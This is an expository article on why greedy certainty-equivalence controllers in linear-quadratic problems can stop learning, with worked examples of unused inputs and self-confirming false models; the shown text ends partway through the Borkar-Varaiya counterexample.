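# Why greedy control can fail to learn: incomplete learning in linear-quadratic problems

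## What is a greedy controller, and what would it mean for it to stop learning?

A controller is a rule, such as a thermostat or an autopilot uses, that turns measurements of a system into inputs to it. Designing a good controller requires a model of how the system responds to inputs. Often nobody has a reliable model in advance, so the controller has to learn one while it runs. A greedy controller does this in the simplest way. It fits a model to the data so far, applies the input that would be best if the model were true, adds the outcome to the data and fits again. It never departs from the input that looks best just to learn more about the system. Control theorists call this approach certainty equivalence because the controller treats its estimate as certain.

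Greedy control takes little computation and often works well. But its estimates can settle on a wrong model and stay there, because the inputs chosen using that model never produce the data that would correct it. Much of the mathematical work on this failure concerns linear-quadratic control, a family of problems simple enough to solve exactly when the model is known.

### The linear-quadratic problem

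Take a room with two electric heaters and a thermometer. Let x(t) be the temperature at step t, in degrees above or below the target, and let u(t) be the pair of heater powers, each measured from its usual setting, so that an input can be negative. The linear model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

A is the share of a deviation that survives to the next step if the heaters stay at their usual settings. If the room loses a tenth of any deviation per step, A = 0.9. B holds the effects of the heaters. If B = [0.5 0.2], an extra unit of power in the first heater raises the next temperature by 0.5 degrees, and an extra unit in the second raises it by 0.2 degrees. The last term, w(t), is noise from sources such as doors, sunshine and visitors. It is independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance σ². In a house with several rooms, x would be a list of temperatures and A would be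 a square matrix whose off-diagonal entries describe heat leaking from room to room.

Each step costs x'Qx + u'Ru, where the prime marks a transpose. Q sets the price of discomfort and R the price of effort. With Q = 1 and R the identity matrix, the cost of a step in the room is x² plus the squares of the two inputs. The aim is the lowest average cost over a long run, and a designer who knows A and B can compute the best controller exactly. It is a linear feedback, u = -Kx, with gain

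K = (R + B'PB)^(-1) B'PA,

where P solves the Riccati equation

P = Q + A'PA - A'PB (R + B'PB)^(-1) B'PA.

These formulas are standard. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) gives them too, but writes u = Kx and puts the minus sign into K. Under the best control, x'Px is the extra future cost of starting at x instead of on target. For the room, P is about 2.04 and the two gains are 0.58 and 0.23, so most of the control comes from the stronger heater. The closed loop, F = A - BK, describes how the room behaves with its controller attached. Here F is 0.57, so a little over half of each deviation remains after one step, compared with 0.9 without control.

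In the scalar case, the Riccati equation can be solved with school algebra. Take one state and one input, with a = b = q = r = 1. Without control, this system is a random walk and drifts without limit. Suppose a deviation x has future cost px². The controller should then choose u to minimise x² + u² + p(x + u)², which is today's cost plus the future cost of the next state. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = -[p/(1 + p)] x. Substituting this back gives a total cost of [1 + p/(1 + p)] x², which must equal px². So p² = p + 1, and p is the golden ratio, 1.618. The gain is K = p/(1 + p) = 0.618, the closed loop is F = 1 - K = 0.382, and the average cost per step is pσ², or 1.618σ².

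### Learning A and B from the data

The designer chooses Q and R, but A and B are properties of the room, and the controller may not know them. It can estimate them by least squares, choosing the pair that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors, |x(s+1) - A x(s) - B u(s)|², over all past steps s. A greedy controller estimates A and B, solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were correct, applies the resulting gain, and re-estimates from the longer record, either at every step or after a block of steps.

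The accuracy of the estimates depends on the inputs, which is easiest to see when the controller knows a but not b. The error of the least-squares estimate of b is then the sum of u(s)w(s) divided by the sum of u(s)². The noise in the numerator partly cancels over time, and the denominator grows only when the input is nonzero. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives the Bayesian version. If the current belief about b has variance v, then after an input u the variance falls to vσ²/(u²v + σ²). Each step therefore adds u²/σ² to the precision, the reciprocal of the variance, so the controller learns nothing about b while its input is zero. The coefficient a is easier to estimate because the noise keeps moving the state even when the input is zero. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) notes that b cannot be studied without activating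 the input.

The quantity u²/σ² is the Fisher information about b from one step. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible observations change when a parameter changes slightly. Where it is zero, a small change in the parameter has no first-order effect on the distribution of the data, and in the linear models considered here it has no effect at all. With several unknown parameters, the information is a matrix, which may be large in some directions and zero in others.

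Excitation is variation in states and inputs that makes it possible to estimate the parameters separately. Large inputs alone do not guarantee it. When the gain K stays fixed, the input is always the same multiple of the state, and the system follows x(t+1) = (a - bK) x(t) + w(t). *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) uses this scalar system to show that when a and b are both unknown, such data identify only a - bK, not the two coefficients separately.

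### The price of not knowing

Regret is the usual measure of how much a controller loses by not knowing the true model. It is the controller's total cost over T steps, minus T times J, the best average cost that a controller with the true model could achieve. The growth rate of regret is what matters. To compare growth rates, we can take a run of a million steps and set the constant in front of each rate to one.

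Linear regret then comes to a million, and the next million steps add another million, because a controller that settles on a wrong gain incurs the same average excess cost at every step. In the scalar system above, a controller stuck at K = 0.5 instead of 0.618 has an average cost of 1.667σ² per step instead of 1.618σ². The difference is only three per cent, but it adds up to about 49,000σ² over every million steps.

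Square-root regret comes to 1,000, and the next million steps add only about 414. The average overpayment shrinks towards zero, though the total still climbs. Logarithmic regret comes to about 14, and the second million steps add less than one. For practical purposes such a controller has finished paying for its education. (Some theorems give the square of the logarithm, about 190 here, or another power of it; the general word is polylogarithmic.)

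There is a simple reason to hope that the greedy controller's total excess cost grows only logarithmically. Mania and colleagues proved that once the estimates are close enough to the truth, the controller's excess cost per step is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. With informative data, the error after N steps is of order 1/√N, so the excess cost per step is of order 1/N, and its sum over a run grows like a logarithm. This argument depends on greedy control continuing to produce informative data, which is in doubt.

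These small numbers are expected regret. Vignola and colleagues note that the noise alone makes the realised total fluctuate by an amount of order √T, even under the optimal controller. In a single run of a million steps, a logarithmic regret of 14 would be too small to detect among these fluctuations.

### Where certainty equivalence is exactly right

The greedy rule originated in a theorem about planning production at a paint factory. In the 1950s, as the economist Judy Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology studied a plant of the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company under a contract from the US Office of Naval Research. The planners had to set production without knowing future sales, and using the full probability distribution of demand would have required more data and computation than the factory had. Herbert Simon,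 a member of the team, proved in 1956 that planners don't need the distribution if costs are quadratic. They can replace each unknown future quantity with its expected value, solve the problem as if it were certain, and get the same best first decision. Once the rule was set up, a month's decision took five minutes to calculate.

The uncertainty in the factory was about demand. Making more paint did not change how much paint customers would want, nor how well the planners could forecast it.

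The same holds for noise in the linear-quadratic problem. The variance σ² does not appear in the formula for K. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with worked code, raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3 in a scalar example. The gain does not change, while the expected cost rises with the variance.

More surprisingly, it also holds when the controller cannot measure the state exactly. Suppose the thermometer is noisy but A and B are known, and everything is linear and Gaussian. The best controller then computes the expected temperature given all readings so far and applies the ordinary gain K to it. Because A and B are known, the controller can calculate exactly how much its own inputs have changed the temperature and subtract that change. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise and does not depend on the inputs. No input can make future estimates more accurate,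 so the controller has no reason to choose inputs to gain information.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1974: for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the inputs have no effect on later uncertainty about the state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the "only if" part and built a counterexample in which the sensor reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The first input affects later uncertainty, but certainty equivalence is still optimal because the input it prescribes, zero, also happens to be the best one for learning. The "if" part, which justifies greedy control when actions do not influence what the controller can find out, still holds.

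### Where the justification lapses

When parameters are unknown, the controller's actions do affect what it can learn. The theorem still does not apply if b is treated as a hidden state that never changes, because the term bu is then a product of a hidden state and an input, which makes the system nonlinear. In Klenske and Hennig's formula, the variance of b after a step also depends on u. The controller cannot subtract the effect of its own input because it does not know b.

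An input therefore both steers the system and determines what can be learned from the next observation. The Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced this idea as dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) describes it as a combination of trial actions, which are taken to gain knowledge, and directive actions, which bring the system to the required state. A greedy controller chooses its inputs only to steer the system, so anything it learns is a by-product.

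Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a scalar system with a steady upward push and an unknown input gain b. The controller had two steps to bring the system under control. In one case, the initial estimate of b was zero, with variance 0.5. Under this estimate the input has no expected effect, so a greedy controller sets it to zero and incurs an average cost of 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60. The effect of that input on the state was unpredictable in size and direction, but it revealed b in time for the second input to make use of it. Three of the four more elaborate rules in the comparison also chose zero.

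A greedy controller's inputs can be too large as well as too small. In five of the seven cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse tried, the best first input was smaller than the greedy one, because a large input multiplied by a poorly known gain makes the next state more uncertain. Not knowing the gain is a reason both to be cautious and to experiment, and the greedy rule accounts for neither.

The obvious alternative, computing the input that balances steering against learning, is hardly ever possible. Klenske and Hennig point out that even for a scalar system with one unknown coefficient and two steps to go, the necessary expectations have no closed form. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) calls the general problem intractable. Practical controllers therefore approximate, and certainty equivalence is the simplest approximation.

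### When learning stops

*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) defines incomplete learning, a term taken from the economist Michael Rothschild, as an extreme form of inconsistency. An estimator is inconsistent if its estimates do not converge to the truth. In incomplete learning, the estimates converge to a wrong value. A controller suffers from incomplete learning if this happens with positive probability, so two runs on the same system that differ only in their noise may end with different models.

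Learning slowly is different from ceasing to learn, although the two can look alike over any finite stretch. Suppose that in the scalar system with a known and b unknown, σ = 1 and the inputs follow a schedule fixed in advance. If the input at step t is 1/√t, the total information about b is the sum of 1/t, which grows without bound. The typical error therefore goes to zero, but very slowly. It is 0.26 after a million steps and still 0.19 after a trillion. If the input is 1/t instead, the total information is the sum of 1/t², which never exceeds 1.645. The typical error then levels off at 0.78, and the estimate converges to a random value near the truth but not equal to it.

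Incomplete learning can occur even with a perfect thermometer, because if the heater stays at its usual setting, the readings cannot show the effect of changing it. This differs from a partially observed problem, in which the controller cannot measure the state exactly. A controller that knows the true A and B but has a noisy thermometer will always be somewhat wrong about the temperature, yet it has nothing left to learn about the room.

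Keskin and Zeevi ask whether learning "takes care of itself" when a controller only exploits what it has already estimated. It might, because noise disturbs the room at every step and the controller responds, which produces data without any experiment. Each new estimate also changes the gain, and so changes the ratio of input to state. If that ratio stayed fixed, a and b could not be estimated separately. But the gain varies less as the estimates settle, whether they are settling on the right value or a wrong one.

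## How can a controller never discover that one of its inputs works?

In the simplest case, a greedy controller stops learning because it estimates that an input has no effect and therefore never uses it, even if the input works.

### Two heaters, one of them never used

A very small example of this comes from Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang (2021), in *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models*. It has one state and two inputs, and it runs in continuous time:

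dx = (B1 u1 + B2 u2) dt + dW.

W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of the noise w(t). B1 and B2 are both nonzero. In the heated-room example, the room loses no heat, and two heaters of unknown strength can change its temperature. Each episode starts from the same x(0) and ends at time T. Its cost is x(T)² plus the integral of u1² + u2², so effort counts throughout the episode but temperature counts only at the end. The controller keeps its estimates from one episode to the next.

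A controller that knows B = (B1, B2) should apply u = -p(t)B'x, where p solves dp/dt = (BB')p² with p(T) = 1. The solution is p(t) = 1/(1 + BB'(T - t)), where BB' = B1² + B2². Each heater's power is therefore proportional to its strength.

Suppose a greedy controller starts with a non-zero estimate of B1 and an estimate of zero for B2. The formula for the second heater's power has its estimated strength as a factor, so u2 = 0 for the whole first episode. The temperature then follows dx = B1 u1 dt + dW, which doesn't contain B2, so the readings have the same distribution whatever B2 is. They improve the estimate of B1 but leave the estimate of B2 at zero, so u2 is also zero in the second episode and every later one. Szpruch and colleagues conclude that the controller never learns B2 or the optimal policy. They assume that the estimate of B1 never becomes exactly zero, which would switch off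 the first heater too.

For example, take B = (1, 1), the estimate (1, 0), T = 1 and x(0) = 1, and leave out the noise at first. The greedy controller runs only the first heater, at -1/2 throughout, and brings x down from 1 to 1/2. Its cost is 1/4 for effort plus 1/4 for the final deviation, or 1/2 in total. The optimal controller runs both heaters at -1/3 and brings x down to 1/3, for a cost of 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. Its cost is lower because the effort term is quadratic, so two heaters at moderate power add less to the cost than one at high power.

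Unit noise adds the integral of p(t) to the expected cost. This integral is ln 2, or 0.69, for the greedy controller and (ln 3)/2, or 0.55, for the optimal one, which brings their total expected costs per episode to 1.19 and 0.88. The greedy controller's regret therefore grows by 0.31 per episode, reaching about 310 after a thousand episodes and 620 after two thousand.

Comparing the predicted cost with the actual cost would not expose the mistake, because the model (1, 0) is wrong only about what would happen if the second heater were on. The model predicts an average cost of 1.19 per episode under its own optimal control, and the actual average is also 1.19. The prediction errors are pure noise with the right variance.

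The size of the loss depends on B2. If B2 were 0.1, ignoring the second heater would add only 0.004 to the cost per episode. If B2 were 3, the controller's cost would be more than three times the optimal cost of 0.33. The temperature readings would have the same distribution in both cases.

A Bayesian controller would at least track its uncertainty about B1 and B2. Suppose its initial beliefs about them are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. After a thousand episodes, the standard deviation for B1 has fallen to about 0.05, while the one for B2 is still 1. But the greedy rule uses only the estimates, not the standard deviations.

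### What least squares returns for an unused input

The same thing happens in discrete time, where the algebra shows exactly which number the estimator returns and why. Take x(t+1) = a x(t) + b1 u1(t) + b2 u2(t) + w(t). Least squares finds the three coefficients by solving three linear equations, known as the normal equations. The equation that belongs to b2 is

a Σ x(s)u2(s) + b1 Σ u1(s)u2(s) + b2 Σ u2(s)² = Σ x(s+1)u2(s).

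If u2 has been zero at every step, all four sums are zero and the equation becomes 0 = 0. Every value of b2 therefore fits the data equally well, and a longer run doesn't narrow the choice if u2 stays at zero.

Software still has to return an estimate of b2, which it sets by convention. A solver based on the pseudo-inverse picks, among the solutions that fit equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which sets b2 to zero. Regularised least squares adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients, so the equation for b2 becomes λb2 = 0 and the estimate is again zero.

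This penalty is standard. Vignola and colleagues use it, and so do Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*. Basei, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic regret for episodic continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning*, include it to make sure a matrix has an inverse, and give it a weight of 1/m after m episodes so that its influence fades. It does fade for an input in use, but for an unused input the equation b2/m = 0 gives b2 = 0 however large m is.

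A Bayesian estimator uses a prior instead of a penalty. Its estimate of b2 stays at the prior mean forever if the prior treats b2 as independent of the other coefficients, but can change without direct evidence if the prior links them. Suppose the two heaters come from the same manufacturer, and the designer gives their strengths prior means of 0.8 and 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the first heater turns out to have strength 1, the estimate for the second rises to 0.5 × (1 - 0.8) = 0.1, and the controller starts to use it. The estimator that Szpruch and colleagues adopt allows such correlations, so their example implicitly assumes a prior without them.

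Missing directions in the data do not always do harm. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) also deals with regressions that identify the parameters only in certain directions, and it bounds the excess cost of the certainty-equivalent controller computed from them. Its data, however, come from random signals in every input. If such signals produce no data in some direction of the state, the inputs cannot reach that direction, so a controller loses little by not identifying it. The second heater's direction, by contrast, has no data only because the controller never tried it.

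### When a useless input gets no signal

A zero estimate perpetuates itself only if it leads to a zero input. In the room it does, because the effort cost is u1² + u2², which is lowest when a heater that seems useless is left off. With other cost functions, a zero estimate can lead to a nonzero input. *Optimal scheduling of entropy regulariser for continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2022) allows the cost to contain the terms 2Sxu and 2qu as well as Ru². When the estimate of B is zero, the greedy input is then -(Sx + q)/R, which is generally not zero. If the lowest-cost setting of a heater depends on the temperature, the controller will adjust the heater to reduce the cost, and may find out by accident that it heats. Off-diagonal entries in R, which make the cost of running one heater depend on the other, can have the same result.

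A penalty proportional to the absolute value of u has the opposite effect. The first small unit of input now carries a penalty, so the controller leaves an input at zero until its estimated benefit exceeds that penalty. An input can then go unused even when its estimated effect is nonzero, at least until noise produces a deviation large enough to justify using it. *Reinforcement learning for linear-convex models with jumps* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2021) mentions this kind of penalty as useful in minimum-fuel problems.

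An input can also be idle when the model gives it a perfectly real effect, as long as the effect is of no use. Vignola and colleagues have a two-state example in which

A = [0 1/4; 0 0] and B = [θ; 1],

with the semicolons separating rows. The controller knows everything except θ. The input certainly moves the second state. But without control the next value of the second state is pure noise centred on zero, so the controller has nothing there to correct in advance. The first state does have a predictable part, and θ determines whether the input can reach it. If the estimate of θ is zero, the greedy input is zero and the data contain no information about θ. In general, the condition for all inputs to stay at zero is B'PA = 0 under the estimated model, and B = 0 is only the simplest way to satisfy it.

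### Where a zero estimate comes from

Designers and software often produce estimates of exactly zero, although a starting value drawn from a continuous distribution would equal zero with probability zero.

One source is a prior centred on zero. A designer who does not know whether an effect is positive or negative has no reason to favour either sign, so zero is the natural guess. Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-step problem had such a prior, and the greedy rule also chose zero input there.

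This can also happen with an actuator that nobody has tried. Suppose the first estimate comes from old operating records in which the previous operator never used the second heater. That heater's column in the data is all zeros when the greedy controller takes over, so with the usual penalty or the pseudo-inverse, its estimated effect is also zero.

Sparse estimation is a third source, and it is more troublesome because it can shut down an input that is already in use. Methods such as the lasso penalise the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets weakly supported ones to exactly zero. The estimated coefficient of a weak but useful input can therefore fall to zero after an unlucky stretch of noise. The controller then stops collecting data on that input, so the estimate can change only if the other coefficients or the penalty change.

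Theorems about successful greedy learning have to exclude such starts. Basei and colleagues prove that regret grows almost logarithmically with the number of episodes if the true B and the initial estimate of B both have full column rank, meaning that no column is zero or a combination of the others. The two-heater room cannot meet this condition, whatever the initial estimate, because a matrix with one row cannot have two independent columns.

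The controller can fail to learn even when the true B has full column rank, if its initial estimate of B does not. For example, if two separate rooms have one heater each, the true B is the identity matrix, which has full column rank. But if the initial estimate sets the second heater's strength to zero, the controller never turns that heater on, and the second room's temperature is left uncontrolled. Zhang (2022) states in *Some recent progress in continuous-time reinforcement learning* that the greedy policy computed from an estimated model can identify the true parameters if and only if the estimated B has full column rank.

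### A small estimate instead of zero

With one input and a known a, a small non-zero estimate of b delays learning instead of preventing it. In an example with a = 0.9, a true b of 1, unit noise, Q = R = 1 and a prior variance of 1 for b, an initial estimate of 0.01 gives a greedy gain of 0.047. At that gain, it takes about 120 steps for the data to carry as much weight as the prior. If the initial estimate is 0.001, it takes about 8,800 steps. The wait can be shorter, because any rise in the estimate raises the gain and speeds up learning. Noise can also push the estimate towards zero, which lowers the gain.

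This delay depends on the system being stable without control. The table gives the greedy gain for three values of a as the estimate of b shrinks, again with Q = R = 1.

| | estimate of b = 1 | estimate of b = 0.1 | estimate of b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| a = 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.70 | 2.26 | 19.1 |

The scalar Riccati equation, P = Q + a²RP/(R + b²P), explains the pattern. The gain is K = abP/(R + b²P). If |a| < 1, a deviation dies out without control, at a finite cost of Q/(1 - a²) per unit of x². As b goes to zero, P approaches this value and K shrinks in proportion to b, so the optimal controller hardly uses a weak input.

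If the absolute value of a is above 1, an uncorrected deviation grows without limit, so the controller has to stabilise the system however much effort that takes. As b goes to zero, P goes to infinity. Dividing the Riccati equation by P and dropping the vanishing term Q/P gives R + b²P = a²R in the limit, so b²P approaches (a² - 1)R. Substituting this into the formula for K shows that the gain grows like (a² - 1)/(ab). For a = 1.1 and b = 0.01 that is 19.1, as in the table. In the borderline case a = 1, the gain approaches 1 in size and takes the sign of the estimate.

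So a controller cannot neglect its only input when the system is unstable. An estimate of 0.01 leads to a gain of 19.1, and if the true b is 1, the closed loop is 1.1 - 19.1 = -18. Deviations then change sign and grow eighteenfold at every step. A few steps are enough to determine b very accurately, but they might destroy the equipment. This danger fits the more general finding of Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, that systems which are hard to control are also hard to learn to control.

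If the estimated effect of the input is exactly zero and the model is unstable, no controller can stabilise the model, and the Riccati equation has no suitable solution. The greedy rule is then undefined, so the software needs a fallback. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues switches to a gain, supplied in advance by the designer, that is known to stabilise the true system. In an unstable scalar system such a gain cannot be zero, so the controller keeps using the input.

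In *On Uninformative Optimal Policies in Adaptive LQR with Unknown B-Matrix*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2021) observe that with one input and a known non-zero a, the optimal feedback is zero only if b is zero. They assume that some feedback stabilises the system, so b can be zero only if a is between -1 and 1. To show how slow learning can be, Cassel and colleagues use scalar systems that are also stable with zero input.

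The protection also requires an infinite horizon. In an episode of fixed length, even an unstable state can grow only by a finite factor, so the cost of doing nothing is finite, and the gain again goes to zero as the estimated effect of the input goes to zero. A controller that restarts every hour can therefore leave an input unused that it would have to use if it ran forever.

### A second input removes the protection

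Instability forces the controller to use some input, but not every input. Let a = 1.1 with two inputs, true B = (1, 1) and estimate (1, 0). The first input alone reduces the coefficient from 1.1 to 0.40 in closed loop, and the model predicts no benefit from the second, so the second input's gain is zero. The average cost is 1.77σ² per step, compared with 1.45σ² for a controller that uses both inputs, and this 22 per cent excess continues indefinitely. If the estimate for the second input is small but not zero, the gain is about 0.7 times the estimate and shrinks with it, as it would in a stable system. Instability guarantees that the controller uses an input only if the model needs that input for stability, and engineers often install spare actuators so that no single one is needed.

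A small non-zero initial estimate also helps less with two inputs than with one. In the continuous-time room with true B = (1, 1), a controller that starts from the estimate (1, 0.01) runs the second heater at one per cent of the power of the first. Together the heaters warm the room slightly more than the model predicts, since the second is a hundred times stronger than estimated. But the two powers are always in the ratio 100 to 1, so the readings show only the combined effect. An estimator with equal and independent prior variances, or with the usual penalty, divides the correction between the two estimates in that same ratio, so neither the ratio of the estimates nor the ratio of the powers changes. The estimate settles near (1.01, 0.0101), and the cost stays at 1.18 per episode, although 0.88 is possible.

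## How can a wrong model fit every observation when all inputs are in use?

In the two-heater room that started from the estimate (1, 0.01), both heaters were running, but the estimates stayed wrong because the ratio between the two powers never changed. A controller with only one input can also keep wrong estimates for much the same reason, since linear feedback fixes the ratio between the input and the state.

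### Errors that cancel

In the scalar system with a = b = q = r = 1, the state follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). A controller that knows neither a nor b might estimate a at 0.8 and b at 0.6. In this false model, a deviation shrinks by a fifth at each step without control, though in the true system it does not, and the input has 40 per cent less effect than it really has. The optimal gain for the false model is 0.5, so the controller applies u = -0.5x. The false model then predicts that the next state will be 0.8x - 0.3x = 0.5x, plus noise. The true next state is x - 0.5x = 0.5x, plus noise, so the two errors cancel for every value of x.

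Noise moves the state at every step, and the input moves with it. But the pairs (x, u) all lie on one line through the origin, and the two models' predictions differ only off that line. A greedy controller has no reason to add an extra unit to its input, but doing so even once would raise the next state by 1, whereas the false model predicts a rise of 0.6.

With matrices too, data gathered under a fixed gain K depend on A and B only through the closed loop F = A - BK. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, describe an accurate estimate of F as the best anyone can get from observing the states. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, calls a change in the model invisible if it leaves F unchanged while K stays fixed, which happens when ΔA = ΔB K. Every change in B therefore has a matching change in A that hides it, so with n states and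 m inputs there are nm independent invisible directions. For example, an aircraft model with 12 states and 4 inputs has 192 entries in A and B, but under fixed feedback the flight data determine only 144 combinations of them, however long the flight lasts.

An error that is invisible under one gain can still be exposed when the controller recomputes its gain. Data from two different gains, k1 and k2, give a - bk1 and a - bk2, which together determine a and b. The error therefore lasts only if the gain computed from the wrong model is the same gain that makes the error invisible.

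A model that does this is self-confirming. Let (A', B') be a false model and K' its optimal gain (the prime is only a label here, not a transpose). The model is self-confirming if

A' - B'K' = A - BK'.

The left side is the closed loop that the false model predicts under its own optimal control, and the right side is the true system's closed loop under the same control. Polderman (1986), in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space*, studies the set G of all models that satisfy this equation, including the true one. He writes that if the estimate lies in G, "we will never change our minds about the system parameters".

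### A false model for almost every gain

The model (0.8, 0.6) is one of many such models. For almost any gain k in the scalar system, we can construct a false model under which k is optimal and which is consistent with all the data that using k produces.

The gain has to stabilise the true system, so f = 1 - k must lie between -1 and 1, which puts k between 0 and 2. The false model must predict the right closed loop, so a' - b'k = f. And k must be optimal for the false model. To express this second condition, let px² again be the future cost of a deviation x. Each step costs x² + k²x² and leaves a deviation fx, so p = 1 + k² + f²p, or

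p = (1 + k²)/(1 - f²).

The optimal input minimises u² + p(a'x + b'u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u + b'p(a'x + b'u) = 0. With u = -kx, the bracket is just fx, and the condition becomes k = b'pf. Hence

b' = k/(pf) and a' = f + b'k.

Only k = 1 fails, because f is then zero and no b' satisfies the condition. Every other stabilising gain has exactly one model.

At k = 0.5, we have f = 0.5 and p = 1.25/0.75 = 1.667, so b' = 0.6 and a' = 0.8. The ordinary formula for the optimal gain, a'b'p/(1 + b'²p), then gives 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, which matches k. At k = 0.2, we have f = 0.8 and p = 1.04/0.36 = 2.889, so b' is about 0.087 and a' is about 0.817. The formula gives 0.2043/1.0216 = 0.2, which also matches k.

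| gain k | closed loop f | a' | b' | average cost, in units of σ² | excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.021 | 5.316 | 229% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.087 | 2.889 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.667 | 3% |
| 0.618 | 0.382 | 1 | 1 | 1.618 | 0 (the true model) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.073 | 2.341 | 1.708 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.530 | 4.923 | 1.828 | 13% |
| 1.2 | -0.2 | -3.033 | -2.361 | 2.542 | 57% |
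| 1.5 | -0.5 | -1.538 | -0.692 | 4.333 | 168% |

As k goes to zero, the curve approaches the point (1, 0), where the model gives the input no effect and the controller doesn't use it. The unused input is therefore the limiting case of a family of false models, and in most of them the controller uses the input. As k approaches 1 from below, both coefficients grow without limit. Above k = 1, the curve has a second branch on which both coefficients have the wrong sign. In the false model at k = 1.5, for example, the state changes sign at every step and the input pushes the wrong way, yet the model correctly predicts that half of each deviation will remain, with the sign reversed.

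The size of the parameter error is a poor guide to the loss. The coefficients (2.073, 2.341) are more than twice the true ones, but they raise the average cost by only 6 per cent, because that cost is nearly flat around the optimal gain. The model (0.817, 0.087) raises it by 79 per cent, even though its value of a is roughly right. A careful initial estimate doesn't remove the problem, because the curve of self-confirming models passes continuously through the true model and so includes false models arbitrarily close to it. Knowing one of the coefficients would help. The curve crosses the lines b' = 1 and a' = 1 only at the true model, though it also approaches a' = 1 at the end point (1, 0).

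With more states and inputs, the curve becomes a surface. Polderman proved that G is a smooth surface of dimension mn when the input penalty is positive definite, A is invertible, B has full rank, the inputs can reach every state and every state affects the cost. G has as many dimensions as there are invisible directions, so requiring the gain in use to be optimal for the model picks out one model per gain without lowering the dimension of the set of gains.

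### Why surviving false models are never optimistic

Like the model that ignored the second heater, every self-confirming model correctly predicts the average cost of its own controller. Under a fixed gain, this cost depends only on the gain and the closed loop, and the false model has the correct values for both. In the scalar system, the cost is (1 + k²)σ²/(1 - f²), and the model (0.8, 0.6) correctly predicts 1.667σ² per step.

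The model is wrong about the cost of other gains. Under (0.8, 0.6), switching to the gain 0.618 would raise the average cost slightly, to 1.694σ², but in the true system it would lower the cost to its minimum, 1.618σ². The controller therefore stays at 0.5.

A self-confirming model never predicts an optimal cost below the true one, because its prediction equals the cost of its gain on the true system, and no gain can cost less than the best one. Polderman (1986), in *On the necessity of identifying the true parameter in adaptive LQ control*, proved this for systems of any size and for every starting state. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, apply the argument to the long-run average cost. They conclude that least squares tends to return models whose optimal cost is too high, and they correct for this with an estimator that favours models with low optimal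 cost.

Observations reveal that optimistic models are wrong. For example, the model (1, 2) has the right a but makes the input twice as strong as it is. It predicts an average cost of 1.21σ², and its optimal gain is 0.41. With that gain, the model predicts that 17 per cent of each deviation will remain after a step, but 59 per cent actually remains, so the next fits will move the estimate elsewhere.

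Data can also contradict a false model that is too pessimistic. The model (1, 0.5) predicts an optimal cost of 2.56σ², well above the true optimum. Its optimal gain is 0.78, and it predicts that 61 per cent of a deviation will remain under that gain, when the true figure is 22 per cent. The data therefore contradict it, as they do (1, 2). A greedy controller abandons models that are too optimistic when their predictions fail, and it abandons most that are too pessimistic. It keeps the pessimistic models that lead it to avoid the inputs that would show they are wrong.

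### Locked in after one observation

Borkar and Varaiya proved that this could happen, in a different setting, several years before Polderman's papers. Their 1979 paper, *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studies systems that jump between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the current state, the control and an unknown parameter. The parameter is one of a finite list of candidates, each with a control law fixed in advance. At every step the controller picks the candidate that makes the observed history most probable and applies its law.

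Their theorem needs two assumptions, which Clifton (2013) sets out in full in *Numerical Methods for Parameter Estimation in Stochastic Systems*. First, every transition must either be impossible under all candidates and all controls, or have a probability above some fixed positive number under all of them. Second, the system must be able to get from any state to any other. If the truth is on the list, then with probability one the estimate stops changing after a finite time. The final candidate is self-confirming, meaning that under its own control law it gives the same transition probabilities as the truth. That law need not be the right one for the true parameter, as Borkar and Varaiya's counterexample shows.

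The counterexample has two states. The system always returns from state 2 to state 1. It moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.5 + (2 - u)α, where u is the input, and otherwise stays in state 1. The candidates for α are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the true value is 0.02. The control law sets u = 1 if the estimate of α is 0.02, and u = 2 if it is 0.01 or 0.03.

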